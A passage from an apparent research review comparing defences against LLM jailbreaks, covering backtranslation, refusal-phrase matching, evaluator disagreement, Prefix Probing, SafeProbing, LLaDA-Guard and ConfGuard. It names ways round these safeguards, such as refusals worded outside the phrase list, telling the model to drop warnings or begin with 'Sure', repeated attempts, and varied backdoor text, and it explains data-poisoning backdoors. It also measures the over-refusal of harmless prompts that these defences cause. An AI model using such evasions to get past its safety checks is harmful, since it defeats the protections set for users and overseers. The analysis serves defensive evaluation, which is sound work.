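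Backtranslation relies on the target model to refuse plainly worded harmful requests, but Mistral-7B gave safe answers to only 44.4% of the undisguised AdvBench requests. Adding backtranslation raised this to 91.3%, even though there was no disguise to remove. The inferred prompts may have been blunter than the originals, because the inference model has to guess the most harmful request. The program may also have blocked some responses just because they contained a word such as "illegal". Zhao and colleagues do not report which step produced the refusals, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from inferring prompts.

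They also tested five models with four of the attacks on a smaller set of requests, MaliciousInstruct. Averaged over the four attacks, backtranslation raised the defence success rate from 19% to 68% on Qwen3-8B, but only from 37% to 49% on Llama-3.1-8B. It refused only 15 harmless prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 40 on Qwen3-8B. The defence probably didn't intervene often on Llama-3.1-8B, since it refused few harmful or harmless prompts. Llama-3.1-8B was both the inference model and the target model in this test. It may have declined to guess harmful requests, it may have answered the guesses, or the filter may have discarded them. A count of the responses released unchecked would have narrowed down the cause.

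### Harmless users in the 2026 comparison

To measure over-refusal, Zhao and colleagues used XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how best to steal a car in the video game GTA 4. Backtranslation refused 37 of the harmless prompts on Qwen2.5-7B and 57 on Mistral-7B. They report counts instead of rates and do not state the number of prompts. The published version of XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts, and if they used all of them, the rates are 14.8% (with a 95% interval of about 11% to 20%) and 22.8% (18% to 28%). They must have used at least 195, because RobustAligned refused up to that many in the same comparison. They also give no count for the undefended models, which may have refused some of these prompts anyway.

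It is also uncertain whether the filter was on. According to its description, the baseline builds on the official code and uses each target model to infer the prompts as well, but the description mentions neither the filter nor a threshold. If the filter was off, turning it on might have prevented many of the 37 and 57 refusals, but if it was on, they occurred despite it. The results therefore show that over-refusal can be a serious problem for backtranslation, but not how much the filter helps.

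The defence also lowered the quality of responses to ordinary prompts. On JustEval, a set of 800 varied instructions, average quality on a five-point scale fell from 4.64 to 4.48 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4.38 to 4.02 for Mistral-7B. On GSM, a set of maths word problems, Qwen2.5-7B still solved 81%, while Mistral-7B dropped from 49% to 44%. Backtranslation never rewrites an answer, so unless Mistral-7B's answers varied by chance, the defence must have refused about a tenth of the problems that the model would have solved. These problems are harmless, and a working filter should catch the wrongly inferred prompts that lead to such refusals.

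### Other benchmarks

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *MT-JailBench* that a multi-turn attack on Llama-3-70B succeeded on 79.1% of requests with backtranslation, compared with 88.7% without a defence. Against GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 86.2% of requests with backtranslation and 84.3% without a defence.

PandaBench, the benchmark that Shen and colleagues built on PandaGuard, doesn't clearly add any evidence. PandaGuard implements 12 defences, including backtranslation, but the benchmark covers only nine. The paper's discussion of the results names several of the nine but not backtranslation, and the paper gives no threshold for it. The paper also describes the method as translating content across languages, although in both the work it cites and panda-guard's code, the method infers a prompt from the response. The published configurations would need checking before PandaBench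 could be used as evidence.

In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a new defence, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes, with seven others that they describe as controlling how the model chooses tokens or steering its internal activity. Backtranslation does neither, so it was apparently not among the seven.

### Refusal phrases distort the results

The defence recognises refusals by searching for set phrases, which can make it look better or worse than it is. Zhao and colleagues observed that jailbroken models sometimes write harmful content and then add a disclaimer. If a model ends a complete burglary plan with a warning that burglary is illegal, the original program finds the word "illegal", treats the plan as a refusal and sends the user the fixed refusal message. The test records a successful defence, although the program never inferred a prompt or computed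 a score. An attacker who tells the model to leave out warnings would remove this accidental protection.

The same search makes the defence refuse some harmless prompts, for example when a draft email opens with "Hello!", and the filter can't prevent these refusals. They occur whether the filter is on or off, so a test that compares the two settings makes the filter look less useful than it is.

Missed refusals are more dangerous. The phrase "I can't help with that" matches none of the 28 strings, because the list includes "I can't provide" and "I can't assist" but not "I can't help". If the target model refuses the inferred prompt in those words, the program counts the answer as compliance and releases the harmful response. Switching to a new target model could weaken the defence in this way even if the new model refuses more reliably than the old one. Developers can check for this by having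 people label a few hundred second answers from each new model and comparing the labels with the program's decisions. If the two often disagree, a language model could classify the second answers instead.

Phrase matching causes a different problem when researchers also use it to score the test. Shen and colleagues include a judge that counts an attack as successful unless the response begins with one of a list of phrases, most of which are also on Wang and colleagues' list. Backtranslation releases a response only if it contains none of the phrases on Wang and colleagues' list, so this judge would count nearly every released response as a successful attack, even if it was harmless nonsense. In PandaBench, the judge consistently gave higher attack success rates than judges based on language models. Its agreement with them was only 0.071 to 0.126 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement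 expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

### The evaluator can change the conclusion

A judge that counts only a rating of 10 as harmful has the opposite weakness. A burglary plan with one important step missing might get an 8 and count as a successful defence. Suppose 3 of 50 final answers get a 10 and another 5 get a 7, 8 or 9. The defence success rate is 94% if only a 10 counts as failure and 84% if any rating of 7 or more does. Wang and colleagues report only the rates, so readers can't recalculate the results with a different cut-off.

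In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how much the evaluator affects the results. They ran eight attacks on three open models, with 50 AdvBench requests for each model, and scored the answers in three ways. The first row of the table shows an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic.

| Attack | Phrase matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with written criteria |
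|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, all three models | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR, Vicuna-7B only | 96% | 44% | 34% |

The translation attack was the most successful of the eight according to phrase matching and the least successful according to Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final responses from Vicuna-7B and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses contained no refusal, but they didn't answer the request either.

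Neither evaluator is always stricter. The DeepInception attack, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, never succeeded according to the classifier but succeeded in 37.3% of cases according to Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this disagreement alone does not show which evaluator is wrong, and that finding out would require reliable labels for individual responses.

Requiring several judges to agree can change the results just as much. For one attack on GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of 86.8% with the attack's own judge and 17.6% when three judges had to agree.

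These problems make it risky to compare rates from different studies. The 94% on Vicuna-13B and the 85.5% on Qwen2.5-7B come from different judges as well as different models and attacks, so the gap doesn't show that backtranslation has become less effective. Comparisons within one study are safer, especially if a second judge agrees. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate some of the Qwen2.5-7B answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Across three attacks, the average ratings ranged from 4.61 to 4.89 without a defence and from 1.80 to 2.47 with backtranslation. Results from both of their judges therefore support the conclusion that the defence blocks many harmful answers.

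### Repeated attempts

Most tests send each finished prompt only once, but a real user can send it again. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama-2-7B the same 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With one attempt each, none succeeded according to any of the three evaluators. After 100 attempts per request at a temperature of 0.8, every request had succeeded at least once according to phrase matching, and half had according to Qwen3.

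Backtranslation relies on the target model refusing the inferred prompt. If the model refuses a given inferred prompt 98% of the time, an attacker who sends the same jailbreak 50 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one response released, assuming the attempts are independent and the initial response and inferred prompt stay the same. Generating the answer to the inferred prompt at a temperature of 0 would remove most of this randomness. But each new attempt can also produce a different initial response and a different inferred prompt, so a developer still has to measure the attack's success rate over many attempts.

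### A test protocol

A test of the whole defence should show which step produced each outcome, as well as how many attacks failed:

1. Save the response, inferred prompt, likelihood score, second answer and final answer for every test prompt. For testing, generate the second answer even when the filter would discard the guess.
2. Compare the defence with the filter on and off, using the same saved responses and guesses. Otherwise random differences in the model's output may hide the filter's effect.
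3. Include ordinary harmless prompts and sensitive ones, such as the questions in XSTest, and report them separately. Record how many the undefended model refuses.
4. Run attacks against the full defence, with a fixed limit on attempts. Run them separately with the filter on and off, because an adaptive attacker may find different weaknesses. Include attacks that use several turns or encoded text, and report success after one attempt and after many.
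5. Report the share of responses released unchecked, separately for harmful and harmless responses.
6. Have at least two evaluators score the same final answers, and have people review a sample that includes cases where the evaluators disagree.
7. Give a confidence interval for every rate.

The table uses invented figures to show how the results might look. The figures cover 200 jailbreak prompts, all of which produce harmful responses without a defence, and 200 sensitive but harmless prompts.

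| Outcome | Attacks, filter off | Attacks, filter on | Harmless, filter off | Harmless, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused because of a phrase in the response | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Refused because of the second answer | 170 | 162 | 34 | 14 |
| Released after the second answer | 20 | 16 | 160 | 140 |
| Released unchecked | 0 | 12 | 0 | 40 |
| Total refused | 90% | 86% | 20% | 10% |

In this example, the filter halves the refusals of harmless prompts but lets through another 8 attacks. It releases 12 harmful responses unchecked, but 4 of them would have got through anyway because the target model did not refuse the inferred prompt. The first row also shows that 10 of the blocked attacks would have been blocked without backtranslation. The defence success rates alone, 90% without the filter and 86% with it, do not show this breakdown.

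The filter can only turn refusals into releases, so the uncertainty in its effect is easy to calculate. The 8 extra releases are 4% of the attacks, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 8%. The 20 refusals that the filter prevents are 10% of the harmless prompts, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 15%. A developer can use these intervals with the cost rule from the section on thresholds to decide whether the filter is worth having.

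With 300 attacks, a success rate of 94% has an interval of about 91% to 96%, less than half as wide as with 50 attacks. But applying six attacks to each of 50 requests does not give 300 independent cases, because some requests are easier to defend against than others, whatever the disguise. The interval should therefore be calculated by resampling the requests, keeping all the attacks on each request together.

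## Likelihood as a detector of harm

The likelihood filter can't detect harm by itself, contrary to panda-guard's code comments, because a cake recipe and a burglary plan can both fit their inferred prompts well. Likelihood can help detect harm only if the program compares it with a suitable alternative.

### Why one likelihood is not enough

Suppose every text is either harmful or harmless. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a particular text is harmful:

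P(harmful | text) / P(harmless | text) = [P(harmful) / P(harmless)] × [P(text | harmful) / P(text | harmless)].

On the right, the prior odds describe how common harmful texts are. The likelihood ratio compares this text's probability among harmful texts with its probability among harmless ones.

The overall likelihood, P(text), does not appear in the formula. Both probabilities on the left have it as their denominator, so it cancels. It is a weighted sum of the two class likelihoods:

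P(text) = P(harmful) · P(text | harmful) + P(harmless) · P(text | harmless).

The same total can come almost entirely from either class, so it doesn't settle which class the text belongs to.

The same argument applies to the filter's score, which is conditional on the inferred prompt S'. When every probability is conditioned on S', the odds of harm depend on the ratio of P(O | S', harmful) to P(O | S', harmless), but the filter computes only P(O | S').

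Suppose a target model has written two fluent 50-token recipes, one for a cake and one for a poison, and the inference model has guessed both requests correctly.

| Average log-probability per token | Cake recipe | Poison recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Given the inferred prompt (the filter's score) | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Under a model of harmless texts | −1.50 | −1.62 |
| Under a model of harmful texts | −1.62 | −1.50 |

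The filter gives both recipes the same score. The class models' log-likelihoods differ by only 0.12 per token, but over 50 tokens this adds up to 6, a likelihood ratio of about 400 in favour of harm for the poison recipe and against it for the cake recipe. If one text in a thousand is harmful, the poison recipe has about a 29% chance of being harmful, and the cake recipe about one chance in 400,000.

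In practice the poison recipe would probably score a little lower than the cake recipe, because safety training makes a model unlikely to start complying with a harmful request. A developer who treated a high score as a sign of harm would then be more suspicious of the cake recipe than of the poison recipe.

### Good fit matters after a refusal

The score carries some information about harm when the program combines it with the second answer. If the target model refuses the inferred prompt, the likely explanations are that the user asked for something harmful or that the inference model guessed badly. A good fit makes a bad guess less likely, so it raises the probability of harm.

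If the target model answers the inferred prompt, a good fit is instead mildly reassuring, because the model has accepted a request that explains the response well.

The invented test results in the previous section illustrate both effects. Leaving out the responses that the phrase search blocked at the first step, the numbers that pass the filter are:

| Second answer | Attacks that pass | Harmless requests that pass | Passing multiplies the odds of an attack by |
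|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 162 of 170 | 14 of 34 | 2.3 |
| Not a refusal | 16 of 20 | 140 of 160 | 0.9 |
| Either | 178 of 190 | 154 of 194 | 1.2 |

The likelihood score is almost no evidence of harm unless it is combined with the model's answer to the inferred prompt. If the model refuses that prompt, the odds of an attack are 5 to 1. They rise to about 12 to 1 if the prompt also passes the likelihood filter, and fall to 2 to 5 if it fails.

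These odds assume equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests. If only one request in a thousand were an attack, even a refusal with a good fit would come from a harmless user about 86 times as often as from an attacker, so the score can't make up for a target model that refuses many harmless guesses.

### Relevance and harm in practice

If harmful responses usually fitted their prompts better than harmless ones, the score might still work as a rough detector. *SafeTune* (d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues, 2026) seems to support this. It tested four small models, each with roughly a billion parameters, on 137 prompts that invite harmful answers, and each model answered every prompt three times. A classifier judged whether each response was harmful, and a cross-encoder, a model that reads two texts together, rated the response's similarity to its prompt. Across the 548 combinations of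 model and prompt, the rank correlation between harmfulness and similarity was 0.557.

Refusals may explain much of this correlation. Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful responses 5.6% and 2.9% of the time, and often replied with a stock refusal that shares little with the prompt. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 gave harmful responses 29.2% and 46.7% of the time, and their responses were significantly more similar to the prompts. A mixture of refusals and harmful answers would produce a strong correlation even if similarity were unrelated to harm among the responses that weren't refusals.

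The definition of harm contributes too. The classifier counts a response as harmful only if it is unsafe, useful and relevant to the request, which excludes completely irrelevant responses. Every prompt also invited a harmful response, so the test included no relevant answers to harmless requests, like the cake recipe.

The correlation can also change. The SafeTune method searches for generation settings and system prompts that make responses both less harmful and more similar to the prompt. It did both for Qwen 3.5 on the two prompts that d'Aloisio and colleagues tried.

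Similarity is also a poor substitute for likelihood for refusals. "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" has little similarity to a request for malware, but a safety-trained model gives it a high probability as the reply. The correlation could be much weaker or even negative if it were measured with the filter's score instead of similarity.

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) offers a better test because people rated relevance and harm separately. Annotators wrote 1,250 prompts, 396 of them harmless, and either GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each one with content filtering turned off. Annotators rated the severity of harm in each prompt and response on a four-level scale, and the relevance of each response on a three-level scale.

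| Harm in the response | Responses | Fully relevant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,109 | 91.1% |
| Low | 95 | 92.6% |
| Medium | 39 | 64.1% |
| High | 7 | 85.7% |

Overall, about 84% of the harmful responses and 91% of the harmless ones were fully relevant. The correlation between harmfulness and relevance was −0.071, so harmful responses were, if anything, slightly less relevant. The difference from SafeTune probably comes largely from how refusals were rated. These annotators gave full marks to refusals that addressed the request and offered a safe alternative, and gave stock refusals the lowest rating.

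In eight cases, a model answered an already harmful prompt with something more severe, and all eight responses were fully relevant. About 1,010 harmless responses were also fully relevant, so relevance alone couldn't separate the two groups.

Backtranslation itself also has a limit, because a harmless prompt can lead to a harmful response, as it did in 32 cases in the data. One prompt only stated that the thumbscrew was a torture instrument from early modern Europe, and the response described how it crushed the victim's fingers. An accurate guess at this prompt would be harmless, so the target model would accept it and the defence would release the response. Harm was rated low in 29 of the 32 responses, medium in three and high in none.

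Neither study computed a likelihood score, so the evidence is indirect. The human ratings give no reason to expect good fit alone to identify harm, and the SafeTune correlation has other plausible causes.

### Perplexity filters and their successors

Some earlier defences relied on a single likelihood, that of the user's prompt rather than the response. In 2023, Alon and Kamfonas proposed using perplexity to detect attacks. This works well against GCG, whose strings of apparent nonsense are very improbable as text. But a harmful request in ordinary English has low perplexity, and AutoDAN produces readable jailbreak prompts that are hard to detect this way.

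*Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested a perplexity filter on five datasets of harmful and harmless prompts, using probabilities from eight open models. The filter's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 23.4 and 36.9 out of 100, depending on the model. Most of the datasets contain ordinary harmful requests, which are harder to spot than nonsense strings, but a general detector of harm has to catch them.

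Research on images had already revealed a similar problem with using low likelihood for out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike the training data. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that models trained on photographs of everyday objects could give higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on. Ren and colleagues responded by comparing the likelihood with that from a background model, so that features common to most inputs largely cancelled out. The no-prompt correction applies the same idea to the filter.

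Later jailbreak detectors used what the model was likely to write next. Free Jailbreak Detection measures the model's confidence in the first token of its answer, which tends to be lower after a harmful prompt. In the same tests, it reached an F1 of 65.7 to 77.1. Prefix Probing, which compares two kinds of opening, reached 78.6 to 86.1 and did better on every model. Its inventors ran the tests, but the gap between it and the perplexity filter is too large for small differences in set-up to explain.

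### Prefix Probing compares refusals with agreement

Prefix Probing estimates whether a prompt is harmful from how strongly the target model leans towards refusing it. The program keeps a short list of refusing openings, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't provide help on that", and a list of agreeing ones, such as "Sure, I'll explain in detail". For a prompt x, the score is

s(x) = average log P(refusing openings | x) − average log P(agreeing openings | x).

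The program averages the log-probabilities of each opening's tokens, then averages the results over the openings in each list. If the score exceeds a threshold, it flags the prompt as harmful.

Suppose a user asks for a burglary plan, and the refusing openings average −0.9 per token while the agreeing ones average −3.4. The score is the difference, 2.5. For a cake recipe request, the averages might be −4.1 and −0.8, which gives −3.3. A threshold of 0 separates the two prompts. Both scores use the same openings, so the difference between them can only come from the prompt.

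A compliant opening has a low probability after a harmful request, which causes errors in the likelihood filter. Prefix Probing uses this effect to detect harm.

The scoring is also fast. When a model processes a prompt, it can store its intermediate results and reuse them for any text that follows, so the program only has to process the few tokens of each opening. Checking ten openings took 3 to 15 milliseconds with the stored results, compared with 24 to 246 milliseconds without them.

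Prefix Probing's speed is probably a more important advantage than its accuracy. Asking each model whether the prompt was harmful gave an F1 of 82.9 to 86.7, about the same as Prefix Probing for most models, but the model had to generate a written judgement. Backtranslation scored between 45.7 and 78.5 in these tests. This comparison is a little unfair, because backtranslation is designed to stop harmful responses and may correctly release a harmless response to a harmful prompt.

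The choice of openings matters a great deal. Yang and colleagues used a search to find good ones for each model, starting from 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts. For each candidate opening, the search computes

Δ = average log-probability after harmless prompts − average log-probability after harmful prompts.

A large positive Δ identifies a useful agreeing opening, and a large negative Δ identifies a useful refusing one. The program builds openings one token at a time and keeps only the best candidates at each step. Some of the results look sensible, such as "I can't help" for Llama-3.1-70B, but others are fragments that no person would have chosen.

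The table compares handwritten openings with those from the search. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | AUC, handwritten | AUC, searched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.91 | 0.92 |

With handwritten openings, the score for Qwen3-8B ranked harmless prompts above harmful ones more often than not. Qwen3 models can write reasoning before they answer, so "Sure" and "I'm sorry" may not be natural openings for them. Openings found for reasoning models worked poorly on ordinary chat models, and vice versa, but openings often transferred from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family.

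A more serious weakness is that the score depends directly on a prompt that the attacker wrote. An instruction to begin with "Sure" makes agreeing openings more probable and so lowers the harm score. On WildGuardTest, which includes many jailbreaks, Prefix Probing had an F1 of 80.8 to 82.1 with three of the stronger models, compared with 88 to 90 for the best dedicated safety classifiers.

Backtranslation could avoid some of this weakness by applying Prefix Probing to the inferred prompt instead of the original one. The score would then replace the second answer and the search for refusal phrases, which misses refusals with unfamiliar wording. The likelihood filter would still have to check whether the inferred prompt fits the response. This combination would need its own tests and threshold, because the published results are for users' prompts, not inferred ones.

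### SafeProbing scores a warning

Zhao and colleagues designed SafeProbing, the detector that ranked first in their comparison. Jailbroken models sometimes add disclaimers, which suggests that harmful content still makes a warning more probable. SafeProbing uses this by measuring the probability of a warning without waiting for the model to write one.

While the target model is writing, the program takes a copy of the unfinished response, adds "Note that this is", and computes how well the model predicts the words "illegal and unethical":

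L = −(1/n) Σ log P(d_i | prompt, response so far, "Note that this is", d_1 … d_i-1), with i running from 1 to n.

Here d_1 to d_n are the tokens of "illegal and unethical". L is a loss, so a low value means the warning is a likely continuation. The program checks a random 20% of the steps in the response. If L falls below a threshold τ at any check, the program stops the model and returns a fixed refusal message.

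SafeProbing's usual threshold, τ = 2.0, is easy to confuse with the likelihood filter's, γ = −2.0. Both correspond to a typical probability of 0.135 per token. SafeProbing blocks a response when the warning is more probable than this, whereas the filter releases a response that is itself less probable than this. Raising τ therefore makes SafeProbing stricter, while raising γ makes backtranslation more permissive.

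The full version of SafeProbing uses a copy of the target model with extra training on about 1,000 examples, which makes the warning more probable after harmful text and less probable after harmless text. The results without this training are a better test of whether ordinary likelihoods already distinguish harmful from harmless text. The table gives success rates averaged over three attacks (AutoDAN-Turbo, DRA and ReNeLLM) and the number of harmless XSTest prompts refused.

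| Version | Qwen2.5-7B, defence success | Qwen2.5-7B, refusals | Mistral-7B, defence success | Mistral-7B, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, τ = 1.0 | 75.1% | 10 | 69.5% | 2 |
| Untrained, τ = 1.5 | 84.7% | 15 | 80.4% | 4 |
| Untrained, τ = 2.0 | 90.3% | 23 | 87.4% | 17 |
| Untrained, τ = 2.5 | 93.1% | 38 | 93.1% | 51 |
| Trained, τ = 2.0 | 93.1% | 18 | 97.8% | 11 |

Even without training, the likelihood of the warning clearly separates many harmful responses from harmless ones. At τ = 1.5, the untrained version has higher success rates than backtranslation on these attacks, with fewer refusals. However, on Mistral-7B, tightening the threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 raises the success rate by less than 6 percentage points and triples the number of harmless prompts refused.

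The timing of the check matters because harmful responses often end harmlessly. In one example, a jailbroken model wrote a guide to identity theft. The loss was 4.37 after the introduction and fell to 0.16 after a step on obtaining personal details. It rose to 5.29 after a closing paragraph about protecting people from identity theft, so a single check at the end would have missed the harmful content.

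This happens often enough to ruin the defence on some models. Even with training, one check after the full response stopped only 28.8% of AutoDAN-Turbo attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, barely more than the 26.7% that failed without the defence. Checking 5% of the steps raised the rate to 93.1%. On Mistral-7B, one final check stopped 86.9%. More checks also give a harmless response more chances to trigger an alarm, but the published comparison of checking rates doesn't include refusals.

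The wording of the warning greatly affects the loss. On harmful responses that AutoDAN had obtained from Qwen2.5-7B, the average loss was 0.58 for "illegal and unethical", 2.28 for "against the law" and 4.39 for "not allowed and harmful". With τ at 2.0, a filter using the last phrase would miss almost every attack, although the phrase describes the responses reasonably well.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that "illegal and unethical" detects harm best because it has the lowest loss. By Bayes' rule, low loss isn't sufficient, because a phrase could be likely after harmless responses too. Their other results show that this phrase does separate harmful responses from harmless ones, but they compared it with the other phrases only on harmful responses. One of the others might work just as well with its own threshold.

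On the smaller MaliciousInstruct set, the untrained version with a threshold of τ = 2.0 stopped 92% of DRA attacks on Mistral-7B and 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only 50% on Qwen3-8B and 48% on Llama-3.1-8B. A developer would therefore have to calibrate τ for each model, as with the likelihood filter.

### LLaDA-Guard compares the two classes directly

Prefix Probing and SafeProbing both ask how likely a certain reaction is, given the user's prompt or the response. LLaDA-Guard instead computes how likely the text is, given a label, which is the ratio that appears in Bayes' rule. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, define its score as

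s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe).

A positive score means that the label "unsafe" explains the text better. The text can be a user's prompt, or a response with the prompt as context.

LLaDA-Guard uses a masked diffusion model, a language model that fills in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA-Guard hides a random 15% of the tokens, gives the model the label "unsafe", and measures how much probability the model gives to the hidden tokens. It then does the same with the label "safe". For each label, it averages the results over three random selections of tokens and scales them up to the length of the whole text.

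The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives a theoretical reason to use this ratio, because no other test with the same rate of false alarms detects more harmful texts. This guarantee requires the true likelihoods of the text in each class, so it doesn't extend to LLaDA-Guard, which only estimates them. Each estimate approximates a lower bound on the true log-likelihood, and the difference between two lower bounds can be higher or lower than the true difference.

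The standard threshold of 0 also assumes that harmful and harmless texts are equally common. If one text in a thousand is harmful, a score of 0 means a 0.1% chance of harm, and the score must exceed about 6.9 for harm to be more likely than not.

The model trained on 40,000 labelled examples, learning both to separate the two classes and to predict the text accurately under the correct label. Its average F1 on six test datasets was 84.9, compared with 84.8 for WildGuard and 82.8 for the largest Qwen3Guard, two classifiers that give a verdict directly. Qwen3Guard did slightly better, 94.1 to 92.7, on a measure that covers all thresholds instead of one.

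Lek and colleagues also had the same trained model give a direct verdict. Using the ratio instead raised F1 by an average of 4.1 points across five datasets. The gains were 8.8 and 7.7 points on the two datasets of responses but less than 2 points on each of the three datasets of prompts. The comparison may favour the ratio, because training had prepared the model to compute it.

Another test measured how much the prompt affects a detector's label for a response. It paired each of 250 safe responses with both a safe prompt and an unsafe one. Switching to the unsafe prompt raised the share of responses labelled unsafe by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. Two other classifiers, ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, avoided the problem almost completely by using separate instructions for prompts and responses, so a likelihood ratio isn't the only solution.

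LLaDA-Guard needs no access to the target model, since it reads only the text. But a developer has to run a separate model with 8 billion parameters, and the ratio is reliable only for the kinds of harm in its training examples.

### When high likelihood is the warning sign

A perplexity filter treats improbable text as suspicious, but *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) detects backdoors by treating probable text as suspicious. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model through its training data. The model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a rare word or a particular writing style, makes it produce the attacker's chosen text. In the main tests, this text was a command to download and run a malicious program.

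Planting a backdoor usually means repeating the same text many times in the training data. If 10% of 10,000 training examples contain the text and training runs through the data three times, the model is trained on the text 3,000 times and on each ordinary example only three times. The model memorises the text and later reproduces it with almost no uncertainty.

ConfGuard raises an alarm when ten consecutive tokens each have a probability above 0.99. It checks each token instead of the average because a single uncertain token is important evidence that the model could have continued differently. An average can hide that token. For example, nine tokens at 0.999 and one at 0.6 have an average log-probability of only −0.05. Ordinary text contains many uncertain tokens, and each one resets the count.

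With Llama-3.1-8B, ConfGuard detected between 97.0% and 99.4% of backdoor responses on average, depending on the dataset, and falsely flagged 1.7% to 7.8% of ordinary ones. On one of the datasets, a perplexity detector caught 88.9% of backdoor responses but falsely flagged 53.0% of ordinary ones.

These figures give the likelihood ratios used in Bayes' rule. On the dataset with the best results, an alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by about 60. On the worst combination, Qwen2.5-7B with a set of common-sense questions, the false-alarm rate was 18.6%, so an alarm multiplies the odds by only about 5. The model may have seen similar questions in training, which would have made it unusually certain of its harmless answers.

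False alarms could be more common in real use. The tests stopped every response after 50 tokens, and a longer response has more chances to contain ten predictable tokens in a row. Quotations, standard legal text and code would be particularly likely to contain such runs. An attacker could also train the backdoor with several versions of the same text, which might introduce enough uncertainty to break up the run of predictable tokens.

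ConfGuard detects memorisation, not harm in general, so it would probably miss a newly written burglary plan. But its results are another reason not to treat high likelihood as a sign of safety.

### The scores side by side

In the table, "supplied text" means words that the model did not generate itself.

| Method | Text scored | Comparison made | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
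| Likelihood filter | The response, given the inferred prompt | Average log-probability against γ | The target model's log-probabilities for supplied text | Measures fit, which says little about harm without the second answer |
| Perplexity filter | The user's prompt | Perplexity against a threshold | Any model's log-probabilities for supplied text | Misses harmful requests in ordinary language |
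| Prefix Probing | Fixed openings, given the user's prompt | Refusing openings against agreeing ones | The target model's log-probabilities for supplied text | The attacker writes the prompt, and the best openings differ by model |
| SafeProbing | "Illegal and unethical", after part of the response | Loss against τ | The target model's log-probabilities for supplied text, while it is writing | The threshold depends on the model and the wording |
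| LLaDA-Guard | The prompt or the response | Likelihood under "unsafe" against likelihood under "safe" | The text alone, plus a separately trained model | Depends on labelled examples of both classes |
| ConfGuard | The response, as the model writes it | Ten tokens in a row against a probability of 0.99 | The probability of each generated token | Detects only memorised text, which may be harmless |
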